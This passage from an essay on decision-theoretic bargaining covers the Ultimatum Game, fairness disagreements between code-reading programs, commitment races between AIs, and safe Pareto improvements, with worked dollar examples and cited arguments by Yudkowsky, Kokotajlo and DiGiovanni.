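The rule enforces an equal split but doesn't justify it. A responder that accepted offers below $9 with probability just under 1/(10 − x) would lead the same proposer to offer $9. The commenter who proposed the rule acknowledged this and compared demanding more than half to defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

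In the essay's version, Becky might promise a friend $10,000 if she ever accepts less than $99.99, which would force Adam to offer her that much. Proposers can use the same tactic. If Adam has already bound himself to offer a cent, Becky's promise only ensures that they both get nothing, so each wants to commit first.

### Honest disagreements about fairness

Even players who want only a fair share may disagree about what it is. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 points if both cooperate in every round, and 8 if both always defect. Suppose the second program will cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, but only if the first always cooperates. The first would then get 9 and the second 14. Although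 9 is better than the 8 from mutual defection, Yudkowsky thinks the first program should refuse, because otherwise every program that reads its code will offer it the same bargain.

Suppose the second program sincerely believes that 11 for the first and 13 for itself would be fair. Yudkowsky suggests that they might settle on 10 and 11. The second program gets less than the 12 it would have had under the first one's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by having, or pretending to have, a different idea. The general principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one.

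Stuart Armstrong replied that each program could get what the other considers its fair share, which is 11 for the first and 12 for the second. Both do better than with 10 and 11. But a player's idea of fairness then affects only the other player's payoff, so a player loses nothing by being mean. One commenter imagined "pirates", who care about their own payoff first but break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other player. Under Armstrong's rule, pirates could do as much harm as they liked without lowering their own payoffs, while even a tiny penalty for unfairness would deter them. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalized the approach to games in which each player has a set of outcomes it considers free of exploitation.

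The penalty costs money when the disagreement is sincere. If a proposer insists on a 6 to 4 split because it thinks it did more of the work, a responder following the probabilistic rule refuses about one time in six, and the two lose $1.67 on average. If the proposer thinks a 9 to 1 split is fair, they lose $4.44 on average. Always refusing would lose the whole $10 in both cases, so the rule reduces the loss from disagreements but doesn't resolve them.

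### Stubborn proposers

A policy of refusing low offers helps the responder only if it affects what the proposer offers. One commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* described a "5%-Bot" that always offers 5 per cent. Even an updateless responder should accept the 5 per cent, since no policy could have produced a better offer.

With a prior over proposers, we can say when the responder should yield. Suppose a fraction s of proposers always offer $1, while the rest predict the responder and make whichever whole-dollar offer of at least $1 earns them the most.

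| Responder's policy | Expected dollars |
|---|---|
| Accept every offer | 1 |
| Refuse everything below $5 | 5(1 − s) |
| Follow the probabilistic rule | about 5(1 − s) + (5/9)s |

Refusing everything below $5 is better than accepting every offer if fewer than 80 per cent of proposers are stubborn, and the probabilistic rule is better than accepting every offer if fewer than 90 per cent are. If more than 90 per cent are stubborn, the weak side should take the dollar. It yields because it expects most proposers to be stubborn, not because of what it would have wanted as a proposer.

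This calculation treats s as fixed, though. If people build stubborn proposers because responders give in to them, a policy of giving in raises s. A responder should therefore give in to a machine that would have offered $1 in any case, but resist one that somebody built to exploit responders who give in. The two machines may look alike, so the responder has to judge how the one it faces came to exist.

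### Commitment races

Adam and Becky's rush to bind themselves is a commitment race. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how these races arise among agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, however the threat came about. It also makes threats whenever it expects them to work. In Chicken, the driver who throws out the steering wheel first wins, because the other driver then has to swerve.

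Whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. An agent can lose the advantage of committing first just by thinking, since if it works out what its opponent will demand, it may have to adjust to that demand. Each agent therefore has an incentive to commit while it still knows little, although both would benefit from thinking for longer. If they commit in ignorance of each other, both may make irrevocable demands that are incompatible.

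Kokotajlo gives the example of two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. Years later they meet and end up at war. The two rules can easily conflict. If two players have 10 units to divide and the second can't use more than 5, the first can demand 6⅔ by the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the second 5 by Nash's, for a total of 11⅔.

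Kokotajlo responds to the objection that nobody clever would make such a foolish commitment by arguing that the pressure to commit early is pressure to commit before becoming that clever. Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but he points out that people can't bind themselves at will, whereas an AI might do so by changing its code. He once resolved to become updateless, which he likens to making many commitments at once, and was later glad that he had no way to bind himself to the resolution.

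### Better decision theory and its limits

Yudkowsky and others have suggested that capable agents can escape these races by making fair demands and refusing unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls this the Fair Policy and argues that it works only if almost every serious bargainer adopts it, or if the other side adjusts its demand in response. Neither condition seems safe to assume. Agents that share a decision theory can still differ in how they model a problem, what evidence they notice and which opponents they have met. An agent that refuses to adjust its own policy for fear of exploitation can hardly be sure that its opponent won't refuse for the same reason.

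DiGiovanni accepts that an open-minded updateless agent can correct its policy if it simply overlooked another reasonable idea of fairness. But if two updateless agents each avoid letting the other's demand influence their own, they are back in a game of Chicken, and they fail to reach a deal if each expects the other to give in.

The same thing can happen with $10. Suppose each player must demand either $5 or $9 without knowing the other's demand, and both get nothing if the demands total more than $10. Each believes that with probability h its opponent will yield and take whatever is left, and will otherwise demand $5. Demanding $9 is then worth $9h on average, while demanding $5 guarantees $5. At h = 0.6, demanding $9 is worth $5.40, so two updateless players with this prior both demand $9 and get nothing.

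Correlated choice could save them. If the opponent copies the agent's demand with probability q and otherwise behaves as the prior says, the greedy demand is worth 9h(1 − q), and the fair one is better when

q > 1 − 5/(9h).

The agents need a dependence of about 7 per cent at h = 0.6 and 38 per cent at h = 0.9. The first figure is close to what submission requires in the skewed dilemma with a stakes factor of 10. The more an agent expects others to yield, the more dependence is needed to restrain it, whereas in the skewed dilemma a larger skew lowers the dependence that the players need.

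The commenter interstice replied that the players don't need to be so closely linked. An agent might read its opponent's source code and see that the opponent will refuse a high demand, or it might expect most agents to accept only a roughly fair share. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities matter, but pointed out that a greedy player can use the same reasoning. If agents lower their demands when they see that an opponent won't compromise, the opponent gains by refusing to compromise. And if some agents might be committed to high demands, always insisting on a fair share is risky.

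interstice also argued that causal agents would choose to commit themselves to behaving like updateless ones, so competition should favor such behavior. DiGiovanni answered that competition rewards commitments that others can see and respond to. It doesn't reward restraint that an opponent never observed before fixing its own demand.

His case against relying on decision theory alone seems right, but it doesn't show that disasters are likely. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of opponents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But he denies that reasoning well guarantees this. The probabilistic rule doesn't guarantee it either, since a responder who follows the rule may happen to refuse a stubborn proposer.

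### Making a clash less costly

Players who can't agree on a fair division might still agree to limit what they lose by disagreeing. Yudkowsky proposed that each side work down a list of offers, starting with the division it thinks fair. Each later offer is worse for both sides than the one before, but the side making the offer bears most of the loss. The lists should meet short of open conflict, and neither side gains by starting with a greedier demand.

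DiGiovanni found a reason a player might not join the procedure. Suppose an AI called Clippy expects its opponent, Friendly, to back down rather than fight. If Clippy joins, a clash will do less damage, so Friendly can demand more at less risk. Clippy may therefore prefer to stay out and leave conflict as dangerous as it was. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

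A more careful version of the idea is the safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every player better off however they would otherwise have played. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) build such improvements from programs that read each other's code and can renegotiate a bad result. Their approach guarantees a minimum payoff to players who each do what looks best to them, even if they haven't agreed on a particular improvement beforehand.

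In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) have the players replace the original game with one that has the same strategic structure but better results for everyone. The players first commit to real actions that depend on how the new game ends, then play it with tokens. Because the structure is the same, they should expect to play the new game just as they would have played the original. They can therefore agree that the change helps them both while disagreeing about who would have won. The paper also considers players who can destroy some of their own utility, pay each other, or sign something like an insurance contract with an outsider. These methods can reduce what two stubborn bargainers lose, but they don't settle how to divide the $10.
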